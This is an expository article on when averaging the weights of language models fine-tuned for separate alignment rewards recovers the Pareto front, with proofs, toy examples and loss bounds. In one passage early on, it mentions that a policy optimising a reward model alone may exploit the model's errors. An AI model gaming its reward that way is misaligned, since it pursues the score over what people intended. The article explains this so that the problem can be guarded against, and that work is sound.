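# When weight interpolation recovers the Pareto front of several alignment objectives: the theory and its assumptions

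## What is weight interpolation meant to achieve?

Weight interpolation combines several neural networks into one by averaging their weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The networks must share one architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, use it when a language model should serve several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They train one model per objective, all from the same starting point, and average the models' weights. They hope the result will match a model trained on all the objectives together. If it does, a developer can later shift the balance between objectives by changing each model's share of the average, without further training.

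"Match" can mean several things here, and a theorem that secures one of them may leave the others open.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) after a stretch of text. The probability that a model with weights θ gives a whole response y to a prompt x, written π_θ(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation is called a *policy*. Here the situation is the prompt and the actions are the possible responses.

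Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a language model's weights so that people like its responses better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can answer a user's questions. They collect human judgements about which responses are better and use them to train a reward model, which gives a number r(x, y) to each prompt x and response y. Then they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labellers pick the best of four responses and trained the reward model to give that response the highest score.

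The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that maximises its score alone may exploit its errors, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ziegler and colleagues therefore penalised the policy for departing from the model it started from, the reference model θ_0. They subtracted β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_θ0(y|x)) from each reward. Averaged over the policy's responses, this penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. The penalty keeps the responses varied and the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, it also preserved coherence, which they had not asked the labellers to judge.

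Several objectives mean several reward models, r_1 to r_N. Let R_i(θ) be the average of r_i(x, y) over prompts and over the responses that π_θ produces, and let K(θ) be the average KL divergence from the reference model. A preference w = (w_1, …, w_N) is a list of non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that fixes how much each reward counts. With two rewards, w alone denotes the share of the second. The weighted objective is

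J_w(θ) = w_1 R_1(θ) + … + w_N R_N(θ) − β K(θ)

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reviews studies of alignment with several objectives and reports that most combine the rewards into a single number, using this sum or a variant of it.

The rewards do conflict in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic team concluded that some of its policies were of little use because training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The conflict also affects reward models. In the experiments of *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements did not consistently come close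 to the performance of the models trained on only one kind.

### Pareto optimality

When rewards conflict, no single model is best on all of them. One model *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every reward and strictly higher on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of reward values that Pareto-optimal models achieve.

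A model is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other model improves *every* reward at once. This condition is weaker than Pareto optimality, and the difference causes problems later. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example with five possible actions, two of which earn (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). The action earning (0.8, 0.2) is weakly Pareto-optimal because no action earns more than 0.8 on the first reward. But it is a bad choice, because the other action earns the same first reward and much more of the second.

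### The recipe of rewarded soups

A developer who wants a model for each possible preference can run RLHF once per preference, on the weighted objective. This is retraining, and its cost grows quickly. If preferences move in steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 runs, three need 66 and five need 1,001. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed to do with N runs:

1. From one shared pre-trained model, run a separate fine-tuning for each reward. Each run gives an *endpoint model* θ_i.
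2. Choose interpolation coefficients λ = (λ_1, …, λ_N), non-negative and summing to 1, and form the averaged weights θ(λ) = λ_1 θ_1 + … + λ_N θ_N. Try several λ on held-out prompts and keep the one the user likes best.
3. Answer prompts with that single network, which costs no more to run than an endpoint model.

Rewarded Soups first tests weight interpolation on LLaMA-7b, an open language model, fine-tuned to summarise news with one reward model that measures completeness and another that measures factual accuracy. Choosing the interpolation coefficient λ requires no further training, but the interpolated model for each candidate λ has to generate text for scoring.

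### Four claims that often run together

Let S_k(θ) be the score for objective k, which may be the reward alone or the reward minus the KL penalty. People who say interpolation "works" may mean any of the following.

1. *No loss against the endpoints.* On each objective the averaged model scores at least the average of the endpoint scores: S_k(θ(λ)) ≥ λ_1 S_k(θ_1) + … + λ_N S_k(θ_N), for every k and λ. With two objectives, a plot of the scores then shows the averaged models on or above the straight line (the chord) between the endpoints.
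2. *Pareto-optimal averages.* Every θ(λ) is Pareto-optimal.
3. *Reachability.* For every preference w, some θ(λ) maximises w_1 S_1 + … + w_N S_N.
4. *Matching.* The coefficients that do so are the preference itself, λ = w.

Rame and colleagues call their assumptions working hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is the inequality in claim 1, stated for rewards alone. Hypothesis 2 is that the averaged models form a Pareto coverage set, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as a set of policies whose values correspond to the Pareto front. Hypothesis 2 is therefore stronger than claim 2, because the averaged models must cover the whole front as well as lie on it. Rame and colleagues derive reachability from Hypothesis 2 in their Lemma 1. They include matching as practical advice rather than as a hypothesis, suggesting either setting λ = w or tuning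 λ on other samples.

Hypothesis 1 comes from *linear mode connectivity*, a notion from supervised learning (training on examples with known answers). In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of an image classifier at some point in its training, trained both to the end with the examples in different random orders, and measured the error along the straight line between their final weights. They defined the barrier as the highest error on that line minus the mean error of the two ends, and called the networks linearly mode connected when the barrier was about zero (under 2% in practice). When the copies were made at random initialisation, only those of the smallest network were connected, and for the others the error on the line rose to the level of guessing. Copies of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images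 were connected if made after 3% of training, while a larger network trained on ImageNet needed 20%.

Rame and colleagues extended the idea to models trained for different rewards. They argue that a shared pre-trained start keeps the endpoint models close enough together for it to hold. This goes beyond the work of Frankle and colleagues, who trained both copies on the same task and data. The only earlier example Frankle and colleagues knew of, by Nagarajan and Kolter, is a little closer to the case of different rewards, because its small networks started from one initialisation but learned from disjoint sets of handwritten digits.

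### Which claim implies which

Matching implies reachability, since λ = w is one choice of λ. It also implies that the averaged model θ(w) is Pareto-optimal whenever all the coefficients are positive, because a model that dominated θ(w) would have a higher weighted sum of rewards, and θ(w) already has the highest. If some coefficient is zero, the argument gives only weak Pareto optimality, because a dominating model might improve only rewards whose coefficients are zero.

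The same gap appears in the proof of Lemma 1. Rame and colleagues take a model that maximises the weighted sum, conclude that it lies on the front, and use Hypothesis 2 to find an averaged model with the same rewards. The second step requires every preference to be positive. This is easy to repair, because any Pareto-optimal model that dominates the chosen one has the same weighted sum and can replace it.

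For two objectives, claim 2 implies the rest of Hypothesis 2, provided that the scores vary continuously along the line and each endpoint maximises its own score. Let p be any Pareto-optimal model. Its first score is at most that of θ_1, which is the maximum. It is at least that of θ_2, because otherwise θ_2, which has the highest second score, would dominate p. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the first score takes every value between those of θ_1 and θ_2, so some averaged model has the same first score as p. Both models are Pareto-optimal, so their second scores are also equal. Every point of the front is therefore attained by some averaged model, and reachability follows by Lemma 1.

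This does not hold with three objectives. Suppose that the averaged models score (λ_1, λ_2, λ_3) and that one other attainable model scores (0.6, 0.6, −0.1). All the averaged models remain Pareto-optimal, but at the preference (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) the other model has a weighted sum of 0.46, while the averaged models reach at most 0.4.

Claim 1 implies none of the other three, and a few toy cases show how weakly the four claims are related. In these cases, the model has a single weight θ between 0 and 1, and the endpoint models are at θ = 0 and θ = 1, so λ = θ.

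| Scores S_1 and S_2 | 1. No loss against endpoints | 2. Pareto-optimal averages | 3. Reachability | 4. Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − θ² and 1 − (1 − θ)² | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 − θ² and 3 − 3(1 − θ)² | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 − θ² and 1 − (1 − θ)², plus one model off the line that scores 0.8 on both | yes | no | no | no |
| (1 − θ)² and θ² | no | yes | yes | no |
| (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) and θ(2θ − 1) | no | no | yes | no |
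| (1 − θ)³(1 + 3θ) and 3 − 3(1 − θ)⁴ | no | yes | yes | yes |

The top row is the simplest case of the quadratic theorem, which the next section covers. The row below it differs only in that the second score is three times as large. This doesn't change either endpoint model, but it moves the optimum for an even preference from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.75. So without a KL penalty, matching depends on the units of the reward models, which are arbitrary.

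In the third row, the averages score above the chord, with 0.75 on both objectives at the midpoint, but a model elsewhere in weight space scores higher still. An experiment that compares averages only with their endpoints cannot detect this. In the bottom row, the slope of the weighted sum is 12(1 − θ)²(w − θ), which is positive below w and negative above it, so θ = w is the optimum for every preference and matching holds exactly. Yet the midpoint scores 0.31 on the first objective, where the chord is at 0.5. Claim 4 therefore does not imply claim 1, and a model that fails claim 1 may still be the best one for the user's preference. Claim 1 does hold if the scores are concave functions of the weights, because they then never fall below a chord.

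### What the front is measured against

The Pareto front depends on which scores are being compared. Let J_i(θ) = R_i(θ) − β K(θ) be reward i minus the KL penalty. Because the preferences sum to 1, the weighted sum of the J_i equals the weighted objective J_w, with the penalty counted once. A model that maximises J_w with all preferences positive is therefore Pareto-optimal for the penalised scores. It is usually not Pareto-optimal for the rewards alone, since a model that drifts further from θ_0 may well earn more of every reward. Ziegler and colleagues plotted this trade-off for a single reward, and policies that moved further from the reference model scored higher but produced less natural text.

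Two averaged models on a plot of raw rewards may thus have drifted by different amounts, and one may look better only because it drifted more. Rame and colleagues state both hypotheses for raw rewards, without a KL term. The later theorem for KL-regularised training concerns the penalised scores.

The front also depends on which models count as attainable. Nobody knows the best rewards a large network could achieve under any setting of its weights, so Rame and colleagues count only the weights that fine-tuning can reach with a given starting model, algorithm and data. They approximate the front with the set of models that retraining produces with everything else held fixed. This makes Hypothesis 2 testable, but the approximation is imperfect. In some of their experiments the averaged models scored above the retrained ones, which could not happen if retraining had found the front.

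### When weighted sums reach the whole front

Retraining is itself an imperfect benchmark, because it maximises weighted sums of the scores, which does not always find every Pareto-optimal model. It does if the attainable model weights form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members) and every score is concave in those weights. The score vectors that some model equals or exceeds then form a convex region, so each point of the front lies on a flat surface with the whole region on one side. The tilt of that surface gives a preference for which the point is optimal.

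In reinforcement learning, a version of this holds without concavity in the weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that, for a finite decision problem in which every random policy is allowed, the attainable values form a convex polytope, so weighted sums with positive preferences find exactly the Pareto-optimal policies. Among deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, weighted sums may miss some Pareto-optimal ones. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with a KL penalty, each preference has a single optimum, this optimum is Pareto-optimal for the penalised scores, and varying the preference covers the whole front. Evenly spaced preferences generally give unevenly spaced points on the front, so models retrained on a grid of preferences can cluster in one part of it and leave another nearly empty.

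These guarantees assume that the policy can assign any probabilities, which a network of fixed size trained by a fixed procedure generally cannot do. For example, tossing a coin to choose between two models gives a legitimate policy, but in general no single setting of the weights reproduces it. The front that such a network can attain may therefore bend inwards, and weighted sums miss the points where it does. The scores (1 − θ)² and θ² in the table are an example. Every θ is Pareto-optimal, but for every preference the weighted sum is largest at one end of the range of θ. This limitation is familiar to engineers who optimise the shape of structures, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) has a diagram of it.

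A perfectly straight front is a borderline case. In an example from *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026), every point on the front is optimal for the even preference, so retraining could return any of them. The points between the two ends are not optimal for any other preference. An averaged model in a dent in the front could be Pareto-optimal without being optimal for any weighted objective, so retraining on weighted sums would never produce a model to compare it with.

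## When do quadratic rewards make interpolation exact?

In the toy cases above, two parabolas of equal curvature satisfy all four claims, and stretching one of them breaks only matching. Having many weights complicates this further, because a reward can fall steeply in one direction and gently in another, and the steep directions can differ between the two rewards.

### Replacing a reward with a quadratic

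A second-order Taylor approximation replaces a smooth function, near a chosen point, with the quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature there. Suppose that training has brought the endpoint model θ_i to the maximum of R_i. The slope at θ_i is then zero, and the approximation is

R_i(θ) ≈ R_i(θ_i) − ½ (θ − θ_i)ᵀ H_i (θ − θ_i)

θ − θ_i is a column of weight changes, the superscript ᵀ turns it into a row, and H_i is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of R_i at θ_i with the sign reversed. Changing the weights from θ_i by v lowers the reward by ½ vᵀH_i v. Rame and colleagues call this simplification realistic when the weights stay within a small neighbourhood. It is fair only if three conditions hold.

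The average reward must have a maximum at some finite weight. Take a model with a single weight θ and two possible responses, which earn 1 and 0, and let the better response have probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward equals that probability and keeps rising as θ grows, so training on the reward alone always stops short of a maximum. Subtracting a KL penalty of strength β creates a maximum at θ_0 + 1/β, where θ_0 is the reference model's weight.

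The reward must also fall in every direction away from θ_i, which means that H_i is positive definite. Some networks have flat directions. For example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next may leave every output unchanged. Many weight settings are then optimal, and the formulas below no longer determine a single one.

Finally, the approximation must stay accurate over the whole region that contains the endpoint models. The quadratic for R_1, built around θ_1, must also be accurate at θ_2. Its error grows with the cube of the distance from θ_1, multiplied by the rate at which the curvature changes.

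In *MAP*, a method for merging fine-tuned models, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of an image model trained separately on eight classification tasks. The absolute values in each task vector (the weight change θ_i − θ_0) added up to between 1.07% and 1.66% of the total for the pre-trained weights. They treat this as support for a quadratic approximation, but it is weaker support than it looks. A change of about 1% was enough to turn a general model into a specialist, so the scores moved a good deal over that distance, and the distance alone does not show whether the curvature stayed constant. The models also learned from labelled images rather than from a reward model.

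Li and colleagues fit a quadratic to measured scores as a function of the merging coefficients, so the scores only have to be roughly quadratic across the combinations of a few task vectors. A theorem about Pareto optimality requires a stronger assumption. It compares the averaged models with every other setting of the weights, so the quadratic has to hold there too.

### The optimum for any curvatures

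Suppose from here on that every R_i is exactly quadratic, with a positive definite H_i. There is no separate KL term; if there is a penalty, let R_i stand for the penalised score. The slope of the weighted objective at θ is then

−[w_1 H_1 (θ − θ_1) + … + w_N H_N (θ − θ_N)]

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms in θ gives (Σ w_i H_i) θ = Σ w_i H_i θ_i. A sum of positive definite matrices with non-negative preferences, at least one of them positive, is again positive definite. It therefore has an inverse, and the objective curves downwards in every direction, so the solution is the unique maximum:

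θ*(w) = (Σ w_i H_i)^(-1) Σ w_i H_i θ_i

This formula comes from work on test problems for optimisation algorithms, where researchers want to know the answers in advance. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2026) derive it in the same way for two objectives in *BONO-Bench*. In *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) prove it for any number of objectives and remark that they had not found this simple result stated in that form before.

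Auger and colleagues also prove that the models θ*(w), over all preferences w, make up exactly the *Pareto set*, the set of Pareto-optimal models. Zero preferences need no special treatment, because every weakly Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-optimal when the rewards are strictly concave.

The formula is an average whose coefficients are matrices. It multiplies each endpoint θ_i by (Σ w_j H_j)^(-1) w_i H_i, and these matrices add up to the identity. Interpolation instead multiplies each endpoint by a single number λ_i. For example, let θ_1 = (0, 0) and θ_2 = (2, 1). Let the first reward have curvature 1 in the first weight and 4 in the second, and let the second reward have 4 and 1. With equal preferences, the best first weight is 80% of the way from θ_1 to θ_2, because the second reward is four times as sensitive to it as the first. The best second weight is only 20% of the way. The optimum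 is therefore (1.6, 0.2), but every average of the endpoints has the form (2λ, λ), so interpolation cannot reach it.

Toure, Auger and colleagues (2018) prove in *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* that, with two rewards, the optimum traces a smooth curve from θ_1 to θ_2 as w goes from 0 to 1. They plotted the curve for pairs of randomly rotated curvatures, each ten times as large in one direction as in the other, and it was not straight. The curve can also leave the box with θ_1 and θ_2 at opposite corners, which Schäpermeier and Kerschke had to allow for when they placed their optima.

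*Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2023) does a closely related calculation without first assuming that the losses are quadratic. It considers models θ_i that each minimise a different loss plus the same quadratic penalty for leaving the starting model, and compares their average with a model θ* trained on all the losses together. The difference between the two is a weighted sum of gradient mismatches, where each mismatch is the change in one loss's gradient between θ_i and θ*. Approximating each mismatch as H_i(θ* − θ_i) gives a merging rule. When the coefficients sum to 1, this rule is the formula above with the curvature of the penalty added to every H_i.

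Daheim and colleagues interpret plain averaging as assuming that the losses have no curvature of their own. This assumption is sufficient but stronger than necessary, because the weighted sum of the mismatches is also zero when all the H_i are equal, even if each mismatch is large.

### Proportional curvatures

The simplest case in which the matrices reduce to numbers is Lemma 2 of Rame and colleagues. They assume that each reward falls with the squared distance from its maximum, equally fast in every direction:

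R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖², with η_i > 0

There is no factor of ½ here, so the curvature is H_i = 2η_i I, where I is the identity matrix. The slope of the weighted objective is zero when Σ w_i η_i (θ − θ_i) = 0, and solving for θ gives

θ*(w) = Σ λ_i θ_i, with λ_i = w_i η_i / (w_1 η_1 + … + w_N η_N)

The λ_i are non-negative and sum to 1, so the optimum is an average of the endpoint models. This proves the lemma.

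The result doesn't require rewards to fall equally in every direction, which is an unrealistic assumption for a neural network. Let H_i = η_i H, where H is any positive definite matrix shared by all the rewards. In the general formula, the inverse becomes H^(-1) / Σ w_i η_i and the sum becomes H Σ w_i η_i θ_i. H^(-1) cancels H, leaving the same λ_i. The rewards can therefore be thousands of times more sensitive to some network weights than to others, as long as the pattern of sensitivity is the same for every reward. The factor of 2 in Lemma 2 cancels in the same way.

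All the claims except matching follow for any positive η_i:

- Claim 1 holds because the rewards are concave. This is true of any quadratic rewards with positive definite curvature, proportional or not.
- Claim 2 holds because each λ is the optimum for some preference, namely the one with w_i proportional to λ_i / η_i.
- Claim 3 holds because the formula gives an average for every preference.

Claim 4 differs because, for any two rewards with positive preferences, λ_i / λ_j = (w_i / w_j)(η_i / η_j), so λ equals w for every preference only if all the η_i are equal.

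For example, suppose θ_1 = (0, 0), θ_2 = (2, 1), η_1 = 1 and η_2 = 4, and both rewards are zero at their maxima. The squared distance between the endpoints is 2² + 1² = 5. At the average with coefficient λ, the first reward is −5λ² and the second is −4 × 5(1 − λ)² = −20(1 − λ)².

| λ | R_1 | R_2 | Average of the two | Preference w for which this λ is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
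| 0.2 | −0.2 | −12.8 | −6.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | −5 | −3.125 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | −3.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | 1 |

With equal preferences (w = 0.5), the best coefficient is 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.8, which gives an average reward of −2.0. A developer who followed the advice to set λ = w would use λ = 0.5 and get −3.125, which is worse than using θ_2 alone. The model at λ = 0.5 is still Pareto-optimal, so a test of Pareto optimality would not detect the mistake. It is the best model for someone with w = 0.2, who counts the first reward four times as much as the second.

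With the same numbers, a sweep over preferences can be uneven because all the preferences from 0.5 to 1 have their optimum in the last fifth of the segment, between λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.

The units of a reward model are arbitrary, so a developer can rescale the rewards to give them equal curvature, which justifies setting λ = w. Rescaling requires no new endpoint runs.

### The exact condition for two rewards

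Proportional curvature is still more than two rewards need. Write d = θ_2 − θ_1 for the difference between the endpoint models. The segment between θ_1 and θ_2 is the Pareto set if and only if

H_1 d = c H_2 d for some number c > 0

This condition restricts only how the two curvatures act on d. They may otherwise differ in any way that keeps them positive definite. *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems* (Glasmachers, 2018) proves that the condition is sufficient. Both sufficiency and necessity follow from the slopes of the two rewards along the segment.

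At the averaged model θ_1 + λd, the slope of R_1 is −λ H_1 d and the slope of R_2 is (1 − λ) H_2 d. The model maximises the weighted objective exactly when the weighted slopes cancel:

(1 − w) λ H_1 d = w (1 − λ) H_2 d

*Sufficiency.* Suppose that H_1 d = c H_2 d. The equation then reduces to (1 − w) λ c = w (1 − λ), which has the solution

λ = w / (w + (1 − w) c)

As w goes from 0 to 1, this λ also goes continuously from 0 to 1, so the optima are exactly the points on the segment. Since the optima are the Pareto set, the segment is the Pareto set.

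To show that the condition is necessary, suppose that at least one averaged model with λ strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal. It then maximises the weighted objective for some w. That w can't be 0 or 1, because the unique optimum would be an endpoint. The coefficients of H_1 d and H_2 d in the equation are therefore positive, and dividing gives H_1 d = c H_2 d with c = w(1 − λ) / ((1 − w)λ) > 0.

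The second half shows that the condition holds if even one average strictly between the endpoints is Pareto-optimal. The condition in turn makes every average Pareto-optimal. So for exactly quadratic rewards, either every average of the two models is Pareto-optimal, or none is except the endpoints. This is because the two slopes change in length along the segment but not in direction, so if they are opposed at one point, they are opposed at every point. Claims 2 and 3 are then either both true or both false.

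Even when interpolation is not exact, the averaged weights can miss the Pareto set by only a negligible amount. The size of the loss depends on how much the rewards' curvatures differ and has to be calculated separately.

For w to match λ, c must equal 1, that is, H_1 d = H_2 d. When the curvatures are proportional, c = η_1 / η_2, and the map from w to λ is the one derived earlier.

The condition can hold even when H_1 and H_2 are not proportional. For example, if θ_1 = (0, 0), θ_2 = (2, 1) and H_1 = 2I stay as in the table, but H_2 now has rows (10, −4) and (−4, 16), then H_1 d = (4, 2) and H_2 d = (16, 8), so the condition holds with c = 1/4. The second reward still has four times the curvature of the first along d, but it has nine times the curvature at right angles to d, so the matrices are not proportional. Every entry in the table stays the same.

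If the second endpoint is instead (2, 2) and both curvatures stay the same, H_1 d becomes (4, 4) and H_2 d becomes (12, 24), which are no longer parallel. The optimum for equal preferences is (1.56, 1.68), which is not on the line where both weights are equal, and no average strictly between the endpoints is Pareto-optimal. Whether interpolation is exact therefore depends on the endpoint models as well as the curvatures.

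With n weights and two unrelated curvatures, only n directions satisfy the condition in general, so a difference vector pointing in a random direction would fail it. Endpoint models are not random, since they start from the same reference model, and a KL penalty adds the same curvature to every objective. Without some such reason for the condition to hold, exact interpolation would be a coincidence.

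For more than two rewards, Glasmachers notes that the curvatures have to be pairwise compatible, but does not work out this case. One sufficient condition is that some common H and positive numbers η_i satisfy H_i v = η_i H v for every linear combination v of the differences between endpoint models. If θ is a weighted average of the endpoints, every θ − θ_i is such a combination. The slope of the weighted objective is then −H Σ w_i η_i (θ − θ_i), and the earlier proof applies unchanged. With three endpoint models, this condition requires the curvatures to agree, up to a scale factor, only on a plane.

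### Finding the coefficient from four scores

We can compute c from reward values, without second derivatives. Let Δ_1 = R_1(θ_1) − R_1(θ_2) be the drop in the first reward from its own endpoint model to the other one, and let Δ_2 = R_2(θ_2) − R_2(θ_1) be the corresponding drop in the second reward. For quadratic rewards, these drops are ½ dᵀH_1 d and ½ dᵀH_2 d, so c = Δ_1 / Δ_2. In the worked example, Δ_1 is 5 and Δ_2 is 20, which again gives c = 1/4.

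Putting this into the map from w to λ gives

λ = w Δ_2 / ((1 − w) Δ_1 + w Δ_2)

This λ remains the best choice on the segment even when the condition on d fails. Along the segment, the weighted objective is a constant minus [(1 − w) Δ_1 λ² + w Δ_2 (1 − λ)²], regardless of the curvatures in other directions, and this λ minimises the bracketed term. Rame and colleagues derive the same expression in a proof for diagonal curvatures. Scoring each endpoint model on each reward is therefore enough to improve on the guess λ = w. But we can't tell from these four scores whether the best average is also the best model, because they contain no information about directions other than d.

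### Rewards that are not quadratic

Interpolation can still be exact for some rewards that are not quadratic. Applying an increasing function to a reward preserves which of two models scores higher on it, so the same models remain Pareto-optimal. Toure and colleagues use this to show that the segment is still the Pareto set if each score is an increasing function of a quadratic and the quadratics have proportional curvatures. The same argument applies to increasing functions of quadratics that satisfy the condition on d.

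This helps answer the objection that a quadratic falls without limit while many scores can't. For metrics such as accuracy, Li and colleagues pass the quadratic through a sigmoid, an S-shaped increasing function that stays between fixed bounds. This leaves the Pareto set unchanged.

The match between preference weights and interpolation weights can fail when the rewards are not quadratic. Suppose each reward is minus the distance to its endpoint model, rather than minus the squared distance. Every average is still Pareto-optimal, but the front is now a straight line, so the averages between the endpoints are best only when the two rewards are weighted equally. If each reward is minus the square root of the distance, the front bends inwards, as Glasmachers points out, and those averages are not best for any weighting.

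The increasing function has to act on R_i(θ), the model's average reward. Squashing the reward of each response before averaging can reverse the order of two models, for example when one has moderate rewards throughout and the other has a few very high ones. This can change both the endpoint models and the Pareto set.

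## How much is lost when the curvatures differ?

Averages of two endpoint models are exactly optimal only when H_1 d and H_2 d are parallel, and in a network with millions of weights that will almost never be strictly true. What matters in practice is the size of the miss. Lemma 3 of Rame and colleagues gives an upper bound on it for two quadratic rewards. The loss is the best weighted objective that any model achieves, minus the best that any average of the endpoints achieves:

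L(w) = max_θ J_w(θ) − max_λ J_w(θ(λ))

The second term assumes that the developer picks the best λ. Someone who simply sets λ = w may lose more.

### One coefficient for every weight

Lemma 3 assumes that both curvature matrices are diagonal, so that each weight affects a reward independently of the others:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − Σ_j η_ij v_j², where v = θ − θ_i and every η_ij > 0

The number η_ij measures how sensitive reward i is to weight j. Rame and colleagues admit that treating the curvature matrix as diagonal is a strong assumption. They support it with Becker and Le Cun's 1988 observation that the diagonal entries dominate the matrix, particularly at the end of training.

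The proof first finds the best model. Because the weights don't interact, each one has its own optimum, which lies a fraction λ_j of the way from its value in θ_1 to its value in θ_2:

λ_j = w η_2j / ((1 − w) η_1j + w η_2j)

This is the formula of Lemma 2 applied to one weight at a time.

The next step is to find the best average, which has to use one λ for all the weights. Let d_j be the difference between the endpoints in weight j. Completing the square for each weight gives the exact cost of any λ:

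J_w(θ*) − J_w(θ(λ)) = Σ_j p_j (λ − λ_j)², with p_j = ((1 − w) η_1j + w η_2j) d_j²

The best λ is therefore the mean of the λ_j, weighted by p_j. The p_j add up to P = (1 − w)Δ_1 + wΔ_2, where Δ_1 and Δ_2 are the endpoint gaps from the previous section, meaning how much each reward drops from its own endpoint model to the other one. The best λ equals wΔ_2 / P, the same coefficient as the one calculated from the four scores.

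So the loss L(w) is P times the variance of λ_j when weight j is drawn with probability p_j / P. Interpolation loses nothing if the best coefficient is the same for all the weights that differ between the endpoints, and it loses a lot if the best coefficient is 0.1 for some and 0.9 for others.

The last step bounds this variance without knowing every λ_j. Let M be the largest value, over all weights, of η_1j / η_2j and η_2j / η_1j. Every λ_j then lies between a = w / ((1 − w)M + w) and b = wM / ((1 − w) + wM). The Bhatia–Davis inequality limits the variance of any quantity that stays between a and b and has mean m to (b − m)(m − a). To see why, note that (b − λ_j)(λ_j − a) is never negative, and take its mean. Substituting a, b and m = wΔ_2 / P gives the lemma:

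L(w) ≤ w²(1 − w)² (MΔ_1 − Δ_2)(MΔ_2 − Δ_1) / [(w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M) P]

### How the bound grows with M

When the two gaps are equal, Δ_1 = Δ_2 = Δ, the bound simplifies to

L(w) ≤ Δ w²(1 − w)²(M − 1)² / (w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M)

| M | Bound at w = 0.5 | Bound at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.028Δ | 0.004Δ |
| 10 | 0.167Δ | 0.038Δ |
| 100 | 0.240Δ | 0.081Δ |
| no limit | 0.25Δ | 0.09Δ |

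Rame and colleagues plot the cases M = 2 and M = 10 for rewards that are 1 at their own endpoint and 0 at the other. At equal preferences, the best weight-averaged model scores 0.75 for any M, while any other model could score at most 0.778 for M = 2 and 0.917 for M = 10. They describe the M = 2 case as quite close to the optimum.

In the bottom row of the table, M grows without limit and the bound tends to w(1 − w)Δ_1Δ_2 / P. This is exactly the gap between the best average and having both rewards at their maxima at once. No model can do better than both maxima, so a very large M gives no information beyond the four endpoint scores.

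The loss can equal the bound. An earlier example had endpoints (0, 0) and (2, 1), with curvatures 1 and 4 for the first reward and 4 and 1 for the second, so M = 4. If both rewards are zero at their maxima, the optimum at equal preferences, (1.6, 0.2), has a weighted objective of −1.0, and the best average, at λ = 0.68, has a weighted objective of −1.36. The loss and the bound are both 0.36 because the optimal coefficients for the two weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the most extreme values that M = 4 allows at this preference.

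### A worked example

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, use a two-weight example to argue that merging single-reward models with the preference as coefficients can miss the optimum badly. The rewards are

r_1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r_2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The endpoint models are (1, 1) and (3, −1). The rewards are equally sensitive to x, but the second is four times as sensitive to y as the first. At equal preferences, the ideal coefficient is therefore 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y.

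| Model | (x, y) | r_1 | r_2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First endpoint | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second endpoint | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Midpoint, λ = 0.5 | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best average, λ = 0.714 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.857 |
| Optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

Xie and colleagues compare the optimum with the midpoint, which is 0.9 worse. But most of that gap comes from choosing λ = w. The gaps Δ_1 = 8 and Δ_2 = 20 give λ = 20/28 = 0.714, and with that coefficient the loss falls to 0.257. Only this remainder comes from the restriction to averages. (Their remedy, training the endpoints on mixtures of the rewards, belongs with the other repairs in a later section.)

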